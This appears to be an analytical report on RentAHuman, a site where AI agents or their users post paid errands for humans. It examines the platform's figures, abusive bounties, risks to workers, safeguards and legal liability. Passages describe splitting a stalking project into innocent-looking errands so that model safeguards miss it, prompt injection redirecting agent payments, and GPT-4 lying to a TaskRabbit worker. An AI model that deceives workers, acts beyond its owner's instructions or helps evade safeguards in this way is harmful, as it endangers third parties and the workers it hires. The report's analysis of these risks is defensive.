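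The February data give a strong reason to distrust the label. That month, 300 of the 303 bounties were labeled "human", including all 99 that came through MCP or the API. If the site still applied the label by default when YeckehZaare did his count, his 676 would include many agents' listings. The label could also be wrong in the other direction, since a person may pose as a bot for fun. The two studies together therefore don't show that the share of agents fell from 33 to 9 percent.

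Liteplo broadly agrees, though, and told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. His site advertises hiring by agents, so he would presumably prefer to report that agents were doing it. His admission is therefore probably better evidence than the labels.

#### Jobs that an AI may have chosen

Individual cases are as hard to classify as the totals. Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, paid a man $70 through RentAHuman to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying an AI had hired him. Weiler chose both the job and the wording himself. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in slow circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes, and the listing included no reason for the task.

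Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, which summarises a WIRED report, describes a better candidate. An agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. If the account is accurate, the agent both identified the need and placed the order.

Mehta and Deshkumar found other cases that suggest an AI agent may have been hiring. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently working inside a code editor, posted seven jobs in software and design. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot body, with exact measurements, and wrote that it needed a body. A language model probably wrote that text, but its owner may have asked for it as a joke.

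Even the well-publicised hires involved a lot of human help. In March 2026, a bot called Klawfman paid, or tried to pay, $270 to have a lobster returned to the sea. Futurism reports that the process was not strictly automated and that the man who released the lobster complained of not being paid. The clearest example of an AI choosing its workers was outside RentAHuman, where Luna picked the staff for Andon Labs' shop.

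### 800,000 profiles and very little work

RentAHuman's most widely quoted number is its count of people available for hire. The site claimed 10,000 users after two days and 539,000 after two weeks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported the platform's count as more than 776,000 in July, and Clubic found over 800,000 profiles in September. By December the site claimed about 787,000. Roughly two thirds of the sign-ups therefore came in the first two weeks, when the press was covering the site heavily, and growth had stopped by the end of the year.

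Creating a profile is free and shows only that someone was curious. A JURIST writer, for example, made one to see what the site looked like to a worker.

There were also far fewer jobs than it appeared. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads in February, and when Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, the home page gave the number of bounties as 12,049. They found only 303 bounties, which together called for exactly 12,049 workers, so the site had evidently counted places for workers. A single bounty for 500 people to follow a social media account would have added 500 to the total.

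There were 539,000 registered workers and 12,049 places, or about 45 people for every place. Most of those people may never have looked for work, and many of the places were for very small tasks, some of which paid a dollar for a few clicks.

The median bounty offered $25 per worker. This figure overstates the pay for a typical opening because it counts each bounty once, regardless of the number of openings, and bounties with hundreds of openings tended to pay little. It also mixes fixed prices with hourly rates. More than a third of the bounties offered under $10. The researchers excluded two bounties that offered about a million dollars, which they considered jokes.

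The researchers report that 91.7 percent of the tasks could be done remotely, although the site's slogans emphasise physical work. Pérez Colomé reports that about half of the listings in the later analysis required a person to be physically present. Marketing campaigns and creative tasks were among the most common.

#### How many people got paid?

The February study's figures contradict one another, so until the researchers correct them, they are not a sound basis for estimating how many people found work. The text reports 50,953 applications, but the total in the table is 29,953. The text also reports that 295 places were filled, or 2.4 percent of the 12,049 on offer, while the table gives 0.8 percent. One sentence describes the 295 as bounties instead of places, which would mean that 97 percent of the 303 bounties were at least partly filled, although 168 were still open.

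The site's status labels don't reliably show which jobs were done. It marked 37 bounties as completed, but 35 of them listed no worker, because a client can close a bounty manually even if nobody has done the job.

Two people who tried to find work there in the site's first weeks earned nothing. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days on the site in February without earning any money, according to his article, which Ars Technica also published. A researcher who co-wrote the February study followed an Instagram page for a bounty and sent in a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Two early attempts on an overcrowded site are weak evidence of what a photographer could earn there at the end of the year. Some people had completed jobs by October, as Pérez Colomé's Budapest and Porto cases show.

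RentAHuman could settle how often agents hire humans by publishing the number of payments it has released from escrow. In December, its home page instead gave the number of profiles, the number of countries and the number of publications that had featured it.

In his profile in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, Liteplo claims monthly recurring revenue of $20,000 after two weeks. Y Combinator invests in young companies and publishes their own descriptions of themselves, so this is the founder's figure. "Recurring" revenue normally comes from subscriptions, in which case the figure would not measure jobs. If all of it had come from an 18 percent fee, clients would have been paying workers about $111,000 a month, enough for about 4,400 jobs at the median price. That many jobs is hard to reconcile with the site's 303 public bounties, most of which were still open.

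RentHuman, a smaller rival with a similar name, also started in February 2026. It charges a 5 percent fee and pays workers in cryptocurrency. Verified figures are rare, but TrustMRR reads companies' sales directly from their payment accounts, and its *RentHuman* page put the company's total revenue at $92 by 23 November. If all of that came from the fee, clients had spent about $1,840 on human work in more than nine months, though some fees could have bypassed the account that TrustMRR reads.

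RentAHuman may have found steadier customers among companies that collect data. The same Y Combinator page mentions recording household chores to train robots, photographing shops, and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. In December, RentAHuman's home page also invited visitors to plan advertising campaigns in which people hold signs, compare designs and test apps. A person can order any of these through the website.

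According to the MCP manual, the company reserves ongoing data-collection work for a partner called Figure, probably the maker of humanoid robots, and deliberately leaves these programmes out of the tools it gives to agents. Workers join them through the website. This may be the most regular work on the site, which was built for AI employers, yet agents cannot post it.

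## What risks do paid tasks create for workers and for others?

A worker paid five dollars to photograph a shop's fridge doesn't know what the client will do with the picture. A soft-drinks company could request it to check that its fridge is by the door, and a burglar could send an identically worded request to learn the shop's layout.

### How a harmful project becomes a set of errands

A lawyer who signed up for RentAHuman as a worker describes in JURIST how a stalker could use paid errands to learn someone's routine without going near them. The stalker gives an agent that goal, and the agent posts several errands. One worker notes when a person leaves a building in the morning, another photographs an address across town, and a third reports which car is outside a house at night. The workers don't know about each other, and only the agent and the stalker see all the answers together.

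*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares an AI agent that hires people to carry out parts of a crime to the planner in a heist film, who may be the only character who knows the whole plan. Unlike the film's crew, who know they are robbing a bank, the hired workers may not know they are taking part in a crime. For example, most people would refuse to help a stalker, but a worker asked only to look at a parked car has no obvious reason to refuse.

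Neither author documents a case in which an agent did this. The lawyer insists that the danger is not hypothetical, but his evidence is that the marketplace exists and releases payments automatically. The nearest real example is a bounty in Mehta and Deshkumar's February data for finding a named person in San Francisco and approaching them. The whole task was in one listing, so a worker could at least see what the client wanted.

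### What automation adds

People were paying strangers for dishonest online work long before agents could. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from 2011 and 2012 that found that about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts in bulk or manipulating social media. Some of the same researchers had earlier found CAPTCHA answers being sold for as little as a dollar per thousand.

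Mehta and Deshkumar argue that RentAHuman makes such hiring easier than underground forums do, because anyone can find it on the open web, it holds money in escrow, and its workers can go to physical places. But by their own comparison, Fiverr and Upwork have most of the same features. The main difference from an ordinary freelance site is that software can run the whole process.

According to JURIST, an agent can create hundreds of errands in the time a person takes to write one email. Someone who wanted to place that many by hand might need an assistant, who, unlike a script, could ask questions, refuse or go to the police.

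A language model might refuse to help with an illegal project, since developers build in safeguards against such requests. But these safeguards work only if the model receives enough of the project to detect that it is illegal. If the user divides the project first, the model may receive as little information as the workers do.

### Abuse among the February bounties

Mehta and Deshkumar each read the 303 bounties in their sample and independently marked every one as relevant to security or not. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, which is high on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

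The study also reports that the researchers disagreed about 24 of the 303 bounties, which is inconsistent with the kappa it reports. With that many disagreements, kappa cannot exceed about 0.84, and it would be about 0.72 if each researcher marked about a sixth of the bounties. That is still reasonable agreement, but the labels are probably less reliable than the study claims.

When discussion did not settle a disagreement, the researchers counted the bounty as harmless. They then sorted the abusive bounties into six classes, reporting a kappa of 0.81.

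| Class of abuse | Bounties | Median pay | What the client wanted |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Accounts opened for somebody else's use |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | A person to pose as someone else at work |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Information about a place, organisation or person |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follows and comments from real people |
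| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Sign-ups that earn a bonus |

Reconnaissance is the largest class, but it includes jobs that may have been harmless. One bounty was for photographs of a glacier with location data, seven were for phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours, and another was for bringing a man in Barcelona a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar include such jobs because an attacker could gather information in the same way. By that standard, the soft-drinks company's photograph would count too. Without this class, 23 bounties remain, or about 8 percent of the sample.

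Even all 35 make up only 12 percent, well below the share reported for Freelancer.com. The definitions differ and RentAHuman was less than three weeks old, so the comparison doesn't show that RentAHuman was better, but the study isn't evidence that it was worse either.

#### Seven rules and 16 missing bounties

The researchers also tested whether simple software could have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules, which looked for requests for accounts, shared passwords, contact or payment outside the site, help with passcodes, impersonation, campaigns to gain followers, and many openings at low pay. The rules flagged 52 bounties, of which the researchers had judged 51 abusive and one harmless.

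The study counts 51 abusive bounties, but its six classes add up to only 35. At least 16 are missing from the classes, and the study doesn't explain why. The results for the rule that flags many low-paid openings also point to this gap. The study credits the rule with 34 correct flags, but only 30 bounties belong to classes in which any bounty had more than one opening. Abuse made up 12 percent of the sample if the correct total is 35, or 17 percent if it is 51.

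The result of one false alarm also makes the rules look more accurate than they may be. Mehta and Deshkumar tested the rules on the same 303 bounties they had labelled before writing them, so they already knew what the rules had to catch. They say that finishing the labelling first prevents circularity. However, two borderline bounties were reclassified as confirmed abuse after the rules flagged them, and without that change there would have been three false alarms. Obvious spam and test posts did not count as false alarms either. A fairer test would use bounties posted later.

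The test still shows that the site missed easy cases. Some bounties openly asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords and stayed up for as long as the client wanted.

### Dishonest people or misguided agents?

Mehta and Deshkumar say they directly observed people using automation for abuse, such as posting account-fraud tasks with API keys. They describe abuse by an agent acting beyond its owner's wishes as only "partially observed". Their examples are a code-editor assistant that posted software jobs and a listing for a soft drink in Barcelona. Neither is clearly abuse. The drink listing, which Krook quotes, was on behalf of "My human David", who may have asked for the drink.

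An attacker could also use prompt injection to make someone else's agent post a harmful job. The researchers found no example of this, but the experiments on ElizaOS showed that planted text can redirect an agent's payments.

At least 17 of the 35 bounties classified as abusive came through the API or MCP. That is about half, compared with a third of all bounties. But nine of the 17 were reconnaissance jobs, including the library calls, the glacier and the drink. Of the 23 abusive bounties that were not reconnaissance jobs, at least eight came through these channels, close to the share for the whole site. The February data are therefore good reason to worry about dishonest people with better tools, but very little evidence that agents were starting abuse themselves.

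### What can happen to the worker

#### Work without pay

Escrow protects workers only once the client has funded it, and some clients get what they want before then. When one of the researchers followed an Instagram page to apply for a bounty, the client gained a follower and no longer needed to accept the application. Mehta and Deshkumar call this "engage-then-ghost". They think it is widespread because nearly all the bounties marked as completed listed no worker. But clients also close jobs that nobody has done, so a missing worker doesn't prove that someone was ghosted. Only one case is confirmed, though the system allows others.

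Photo jobs carry the same risk when applicants can upload their pictures immediately. Once the soft-drinks company's agent receives the picture, it has the fridge's location, whether or not it pays.

A worker can also lose time and money on a job that never starts. Reece Rogers, the WIRED reporter who earned nothing in two days, first asked for $20 an hour and then $5, but no agent contacted him. Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* reports that he then applied to deliver flowers to Anthropic for $110 and was accepted almost immediately. The delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI startup. When he stopped replying, the agent sent him ten messages, sometimes only half an hour apart, and then wrote to his work email.

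The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a journalist whose last job offered 50 cents for each flyer he put up. He was in a taxi to collect the flyers when his contact changed the meeting place, and when he got there, the flyers were not ready. If the taxi cost $15, he would have had to put up 30 flyers to pay for it.

#### Low and unstable pay

Most people who signed up for RentAHuman probably never got a job. In March, co-founder Patricia Tani told Built In that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. The site had over 590,000 registered workers, so even if each job went to a different person, only about one in a hundred had found work. The job count comes from the company, which has an incentive to overstate it.

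Built In also reported that the founders were fixing payment errors by hand and that a verified account cost $9.99 a month. A worker who paid for verification and did only one $5 photo task a month would lose money. Some people could not work at all, such as the lawyer who wrote for JURIST, who signed up from Iran and learned during registration that bounties were not available there.

Workers with human employers also face low and unstable pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union on US workers who prepare data for AI companies, describes low wages, unpaid training and time spent waiting for work.

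#### Fraud and injury

Some listings may be scams that target workers. Built In cites reports of bounties on RentAHuman that looked like cryptocurrency scams. In a task scam, a fraudster offers easy online work, then persuades the worker to pay money to receive their earnings. Malwarebytes' *I spoke to a task scammer. Here's how it went* (2025) advises people never to make such payments and to distrust anyone who offers money for likes or ratings. RentAHuman's February bounties included paid follows, so a worker there could not identify a scam from the type of task alone.

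A worker can also get into trouble by doing what the client asked. Several bounties were for opening accounts, some of which required proof of identity. If the client later uses such an account for fraud, investigators may find the worker's name first.

Physical jobs add the risk of injury. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* found no mention of insurance or worker protection on RentAHuman's website shortly after its launch. No injuries on RentAHuman jobs have been documented, but the site can send people to unfamiliar addresses to meet strangers. An injured worker might not know who the client was, since the site labelled even automated posters as human and one account used three different names.

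### What the platform says

In December, RentAHuman's home page invited clients to "post anything". The page advised clients to check a worker's profile verification before choosing, but had no similar advice for workers on checking clients.

Alexander Liteplo, the other founder, told Pérez Colomé that the site can distinguish humans from agents because users identify themselves. This relies on users being honest, and a fraudster can choose either label. Liteplo also said the jobs are basic because the company is concentrating on tasks that anyone can do. But a basic job, such as watching a building, can still be unsafe.

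Older marketplaces have more explicit rules. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* prohibits tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others, and the company investigates reports about safety. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* also bans illegal uses. PeoplePerHour, a freelancing site, tells clients and freelancers to keep their messages on the site because its staff use only that record to settle disputes. Workers can cite rules like these when they refuse a job or complain, though the rules do not prove that a company enforces them.

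### Would better safeguards work?

#### Screening the listings

Mehta and Deshkumar admit that a determined poster could get past their rules by rewording a request, keeping all messages on the site, or splitting one large job into several small ones. A divided job is harder to catch because each listing, such as a bounty about a parked car, may contain nothing that a filter would reject.

The site could look for multiple listings about the same person or address, but the poster could avoid this check by using separate accounts or different sites. The check could also cause trouble for the soft-drinks company, which might have a good reason to ask for photographs of hundreds of shops. Simple filters are still worth having because they cost little and would remove careless fraud, but they would do much less against a careful stalker.

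Marketplaces could also limit how many jobs an account can post. PolicyLayer's *HUMANPAGES TOOLS* shows that Human Pages, a rival marketplace, tracks each agent's daily use against a job limit. A limit slows a burst of errands, but the poster can open more accounts. Checking the identity behind each account would make that harder, though not impossible. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, and some of RentAHuman's own bounties offered money for new accounts on other services.

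#### Saying who posted the job

Mehta and Deshkumar want RentAHuman to show workers whether a bounty came through the website, the API or MCP. This would be easy because its server already records the source. Workers would then know whether a program had sent the job, but not whether an AI had chosen it or whether the client was honest. People also posted fraudulent bounties through the website, so a website label would not show that a bounty was legitimate.

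It would help a worker to know that the site had verified a person or company responsible for an agent's account. RentAHuman lets an agent register itself without linking to a human operator, according to the manual on Pkg Stats, so the site may have no responsible person or company on record.

#### Locking the money first

A client should have to put the full payment into escrow before anyone starts work. Airtasker's *Posters Community Guidelines* require this when the client accepts an offer. A marketplace for workers in Russia, also called RentHuman, collects the full cost, including a 20 percent fee, when the client creates the task, according to Glama. A client who advertised 500 openings at a dollar each would have to put up $600 first, which would discourage empty offers.

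Even when the money is locked, the worker may not get it, because the client still decides whether to approve the result. RentAHuman's automatic release helps when a client doesn't respond, but not when a client rejects good work. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore propose that once people have applied for a job, the client should have to pay for the work or formally reject it before closing the job. Someone must then hear disputes over rejected work. Human Pages keeps a case file for each dispute with messages, evidence and a deadline, which gives the photographer a much better way to contest a rejection than arguing with an agent that has already used her picture.

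#### A right to know the purpose

The person who walked in circles outside Porto's city hall for €9 was not told why. If clients had to state the purpose of a task, workers could refuse jobs they objected to, as Rogers might have done with the flowers.

Secrecy can have an innocent explanation. If the shopkeeper knew the soft-drinks company was checking, he might move the fridge back to the door just before the photographer arrived. But the company could tell the photographer who the check was for without telling the shopkeeper.

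The client can also lie, which is a bigger problem. An agent could easily write a plausible reason for each errand, just as GPT-4 invented an excuse for a TaskRabbit worker. A false statement would leave written evidence of deception, which might help after something had gone wrong but would do little to prevent the harm.

#### Human review

RentAHuman seems small enough for people to review every physical job before it appears. The February sample had between 14 and 25 physical jobs, depending on which of the study's figures is correct. About half of the 779 listings in the later analysis required someone to be physically present. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take about 32 hours, less than one employee's working week.

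A reviewer would probably have questioned the request to find a named person in San Francisco, but would probably approve an errand to check a parked car unless the site also showed other listings about the same person. With those listings, the reviewer could do what a filter can't and use judgement to tell photographing hundreds of shop fridges from repeatedly watching one person's home. But if the stalker had spread the errands across several sites, no reviewer would see them all.

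The agent's owner can see the whole project, so Mehta and Deshkumar propose that MCP software should require human approval before an agent posts a high-risk job. Some developers already offer a cruder control. Sazabi, whose agent can connect to RentAHuman, lets customers turn off the tools that post jobs and make payments. The owner's approval would be a good safeguard against an agent that misunderstood its instructions, but it offers no protection when the owner is a stalker.

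## Who is responsible when an agent makes a contract, hires or breaks the law?

Suppose the soft-drinks company needs a tablet computer for its warehouse. An employee tells the agent to find a used one and to pay a courier no more than $30 to fetch it. The agent buys a tablet from a stranger's online advertisement, then posts a bounty on RentAHuman, whose home page lists package collection as an example request. But the agent misplaces the decimal point and offers $300. A courier brings the parcel to the office, the agent approves her photo of the delivery, and the $300 leaves escrow. A week later the police arrive because someone had stolen the tablet from a school.

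The company wants to know whether it really agreed to pay $300 and whether it can get the money back. The courier may want to know whether she was an employee, and the police want to know who committed a crime. These questions fall under different bodies of law, and a person can be responsible under one but not another.

### Whose contract is it?

A lawyer writing in JURIST about RentAHuman points out that an agent has no legal identity, so a worker can't sue it for her pay. Her contract has to be with someone else, such as the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform.

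American law dealt with a simpler version of this problem before language models existed, in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Massachusetts's version of the rule on automated deals, the Legislature's *Section 14*, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs did or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one, for instance when the person does something she was free to refuse and has reason to know will make the program complete the deal. The courier did this when she delivered the parcel and uploaded her photo.

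The act covers any program that works without a person's review, so the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably make binding deals for their users. But section 14 only prevents the company from objecting that no human approved the contract. It doesn't explain why the company, in particular, should be bound.

UETA's official commentary, quoted in TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word*, gives as a reason that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The commentary's examples are systems that reorder stock when it falls below a set level. The intention is easy to find there because someone chose the level that triggers the order. Nobody at the soft-drinks company chose $300, but the company did choose to use a language model to hire people, so the argument that it intended the contract must rest mainly on "use".

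UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, gives a more direct answer in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. If the parties have agreed how to attribute an automated action, that agreement applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if they didn't know about each step. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three factors suggest that the soft-drinks company is responsible. The model's developer wasn't trying to get a tablet, and the employee was acting for the company, which matters under the ordinary law of agency.

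UNCITRAL treats the software as a tool with no will of its own, so a deal made through it binds the company that used it. This avoids a difficulty that Seng and Tan (2021) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*. Some people argue that an agent's deals can bind its human principal only if the law recognises the software as an agent in its own right, with legal personality.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another model law meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this one and others.

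Under RentAHuman's terms, Clubic reports, the client is likewise responsible for its agent's actions and must pay the people the agent hires. Agoragentic, another marketplace, makes users responsible for what agents do with the users' credentials or under their authority. Under that wording, a company might be responsible for something it never permitted if its agent did it using the company's credentials.

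Blaming the software is unlikely to work either. The law firm Jones Walker discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that the chatbot on its site was separate from the company and responsible for what it said, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. The case concerned misleading information given to a customer and doesn't bind American courts, but the argument seems no stronger for an agent that spends the company's money.

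The courier's main difficulty may be finding out who the client is. An agent can register on RentAHuman without naming a person. HRD's *AI’s latest side hustle* describes a possible case in which an anonymous developer's agent, running abroad, hires a Canadian worker and pays in cryptocurrency. The worker would have a contract but might never learn who the other party was.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

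The employee set a $30 limit, but the courier couldn't see it. Under UNCITRAL's model law, the company can't disown the $300 offer merely because it didn't expect that result.

An optional article prevents the courier from relying on the offer, but only if the company could not reasonably have expected it and she knew or should have known that the company didn't expect it. An offer of $300 might seem generous but believable if she reasonably thought the delivery was urgent. At $3,000 she should probably have suspected a mistake, and if the listing also gave a budget of $30, her case would be very weak.

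Publicity about agents' mistakes makes it harder for a company to claim that it could not have expected a wrong price, but also harder for a courier to claim that an absurd price looked genuine.

UNCITRAL's guide applies the article to programming errors, outside interference, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. Prompt injection seems to count as outside interference. The company could therefore disown an offer planted by an attacker only if the courier should have noticed something wrong. Otherwise she would keep her contract, and the company would have to pursue the attacker or perhaps the firm that supplied the agent. The model law leaves claims against such suppliers to other law.

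If the $300 offer is disowned, other law would determine whether the courier gets the usual price for the delivery she made. The article applies only if a country chooses to include it in its law, and the parties can agree to exclude it. A marketplace that wanted every accepted price to be final could write that into its terms.

In the United States, section 14 leaves the terms of an automated contract to ordinary contract law, which has long dealt with mistaken prices. It too generally treats the mistaken party more favorably when the other side had reason to know of the mistake.

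Such rules are hard to apply when both sides use agents. If a courier firm's agent had accepted the $300, nobody at the firm would have known the price, let alone been suspicious of it. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which judges would infer a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and put into operation. It dropped the idea because contract laws differ so much, and left the matter to judges. Two companies whose agents trade often would do better to agree in advance at which prices either side may cancel.

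### Getting the money back

Suppose instead that a consumer had sent the agent for the tablet, and it had paid the courier from her bank account. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card or access code within two business days of learning of the theft is liable for at most $50. The act covers accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes, so the soft-drinks company would have to rely on other law and its agreement with the bank.

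The act probably wouldn't help the consumer recover an overpayment. Its protection excludes transfers by someone she gave access to her account, such as a friend who borrowed her card, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A court might treat the agent as such a person, or as a tool she used to make the transfer herself. Either way, she would have authorised the transfer, even though she didn't want to pay that amount.

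A thief who copied her access code would be different, because she never gave him access. Prompt injection falls between the two cases. The attacker never holds the code, but he causes the transfer by deceiving software that does. Congress did not have this situation in mind when it passed the act in 1978.

If the agent pays in a stablecoin, no bank has a duty to refund the customer, and the blockchain will not reverse the transfer. A stablecoin wallet therefore protects the customer much less than a bank account does when somebody steals the access credentials, but the difference is smaller when the customer's own agent overpays.

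Although the transfer is final on the ledger, a court can order a person to return a mistaken payment, whether it was in dollars or USDC. The company would need to know the courier's name, and she would have to live somewhere it could sue her. Even then, a lawsuit over $270 would probably cost more than it recovered.

Escrow gives the company a better chance of recovering its money, since it can open a dispute on RentAHuman before the money goes out, though here its own agent had already approved the work. A signed mandate with a $30 limit would help more than a different means of payment. If the marketplace had been required to check the mandate before accepting the bounty, it could have rejected the $300 offer, and the company would have evidence that it never approved that amount.

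### Who employs the courier?

The contract can bind the company without making it the courier's employer. Her employment status affects whether she has a right to the minimum wage and who pays if she is injured on the way. RentAHuman calls itself an intermediary and leaves tax and insurance to its users, Clubic reports. In its *Terms of Service*, the operator of AI Agent Store disclaims any part in the deals on its task marketplace, even as a mediator. Amazon Mechanical Turk requires workers to agree that they are independent contractors, not employees of Amazon or the client.

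Courts can look past such labels to how the work is done, and they have disagreed about Uber drivers. JURIST's lawyer compares three rulings. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that the drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber tightly controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. France's top court changed its position in July 2025, after Uber altered its app. In January 2026 an appeal court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion to the UK court about similar drivers.

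He argues that an agent strengthens the worker's case, because the more exactly an algorithm specifies a job, the more the arrangement looks like employment. This seems too simple, since a customer can tell a self-employed carpenter the exact height of a shelf without becoming his employer. It matters more whether the client controls the worker or only describes the result.

According to Built In, RentAHuman's workers set their own rates and choose their tasks, while the agent instructs them and checks their proof that the work was done. For a single delivery, this looks like independent work. A courier could look more like an employee if the agent sent her on errands every day, tracked her between them and stopped offering her work when she refused one.

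The European Union's Platform Work Directive presumes that a platform is a worker's employer when the facts indicate that it directs and controls her, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also requires human oversight of automated systems that manage workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

This fits a delivery app that sets prices and assigns jobs. It fits RentAHuman less well, because the client's agent chooses the courier and writes her instructions. RentAHuman could argue that it only runs a noticeboard, and the soft-drinks company could argue that it is a customer, not a platform. If both arguments succeeded, the courier would have to rely on the ordinary national tests for employment. Andon Labs avoided the problem by formally employing the staff that its agent Luna chose.

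Some duties apply even where responsibility for an agent's actions is unsettled. Under UNCITRAL's model law, a company can't excuse a breach of the law on the sole ground that it used an automated system. If it used an agent to choose couriers, laws against discrimination in hiring would still apply to it where they cover that kind of work. The lawyer in JURIST describes an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon trained on ten years of its own hiring records. The tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", and Amazon scrapped it before using it on candidates. An agent that ranks couriers could acquire a similar bias.

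The lawyer also objects to the word "rent". Classical Islamic law treated hiring a person as the same kind of contract as leasing a house or an animal, and an American labour newspaper complained in 1848 that workers who sell their labour sell themselves. Modern labour law largely replaced that view by giving workers rights beyond those in their contracts. A courier who counts as an independent contractor has few of those rights, whatever the website calls the arrangement.

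### The stolen tablet

In English and American law a thief generally can't pass on ownership, so the school can reclaim its tablet even if everyone who handled it afterwards was honest. The company loses what it paid, but can sue the seller if it can find him. Punishing somebody is harder, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as an act.

Krook analyzes the problem mainly under English law. To be guilty of helping with a crime, the courier must at least know the essential facts that make it one. If she doesn't, she may be what lawyers call an innocent agent. In the old case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child without knowing about the poison. The court convicted the husband, but not the wife, of murder.

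By the same reasoning, an employee who wanted stolen tablets and used an AI agent to have an innocent courier collect them would be guilty even though she never touched one. The instructions she typed might also be good evidence against her.

The courier has less protection if she suspected the truth and avoided finding out. Krook thinks a "don't ask questions" attitude might amount to guilty knowledge. A $300 fee for a small errand, the result of the misplaced decimal point, might show that she should have noticed a pricing mistake. It might also make the police wonder why she asked nothing about the parcel.

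### Does anyone escape responsibility?

The case is harder when nobody at the company wanted a stolen tablet. JURIST's lawyer argues that an agent with a broad goal can issue an unlawful instruction that its user didn't write or review and could not have predicted. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm caused by machines whose makers can't foresee what they will do.

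Krook considers whether each of four parties would be liable in five scenarios. He finds the party clearly liable in only one of the 20 cases. In ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine the party is not liable. Five of those nine concern the AI agent itself, which the law can't convict in any scenario. The table shows the other three parties.

| Krook's scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
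|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime its user didn't want | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user orders a crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Many agents instruct one another | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

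Counting four parties also exaggerates the problem, because a crime needs only one culprit. A user who orders a theft can be punished even if the developer and the courier are innocent. The evidence so far points to cases of this kind. In the abuse that Mehta and Deshkumar directly observed on RentAHuman, people supplied the intent and used software for automation. If the user can't be identified, the problem is mainly one of evidence, as it is with an unidentified burglar.

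The remaining case is a crime that no user wanted. Suppose a human assistant had bought the tablet. If he honestly believed that the seller owned it, nobody at the company would be guilty, and few people would see a gap in the law. If he suspected that it was stolen and bought it anyway, he could be guilty even though his employer knew nothing. But suppose an agent records in its log that the price is suspiciously low and the seller has no receipt, then places the order. Such a record from a person would be evidence of guilty knowledge, but here no person had that knowledge. The law does have a gap, then, but a much smaller one than nine outcomes out of 20 would suggest.

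#### The developer and the platform

The developer could be held responsible only in some cases. Krook suggests that a developer might be criminally negligent if it foresaw that its product would commit such crimes and added no safeguards. But English law is reluctant to punish people for failing to act, and a developer who followed accepted professional practice would have a good defence to a claim of negligence. If the user had deliberately broken the safeguards, the developer could argue that the user, not the product, caused the crime.

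Krook's four parties don't include the platform. JURIST's lawyer worries that a marketplace might avoid liability by disclaiming it in its terms. Those terms can settle who pays whom among the people who accepted them, but they don't bind a prosecutor or the school, which never accepted them. A prosecutor would still have to show that RentAHuman had the state of mind the offence requires, and a listing to collect a package doesn't suggest theft. A platform that kept an account open after repeated reports of stolen parcels would have a much weaker defence.

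Australian courts can infer a company's intentions from its systems and policies, without finding one guilty manager. Krook recommends this approach for developers, and it might also apply to the soft-drinks company if its agent had already bought two stolen tablets and the company had left the agent's settings unchanged. It would not apply to a company whose careful system went wrong once, and it isn't obvious that criminal law should cover that case.

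#### Liability without proof of intent

Krook proposes that users and workers be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent or carelessness, when a risk is common knowledge. He also suggests making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, and making developers strictly liable for risks to society as a whole. He draws partly on the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous can be liable for the harm it does even if the keeper wasn't careless.

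Strict liability makes sense for the company that uses the agent, because it chose to use one, benefits from it, and can set limits and buy insurance. The Animals Act is about compensation rather than punishment, which may be the better model here too. The school mostly needs its tablet back and its costs paid, and that doesn't require treating an honest employee as a criminal.

The case for holding workers strictly liable is weak. The courier knows less about the plan than anyone else, has no control over the agent and may be earning only a few dollars. She could protect herself only by refusing sealed parcels, which would rule out much honest courier work. Workers could meet Krook's milder alternative, a duty to take reasonable care when a request looks suspicious, such as a request to accept a huge transfer of money.

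### Should the agent be a legal person?

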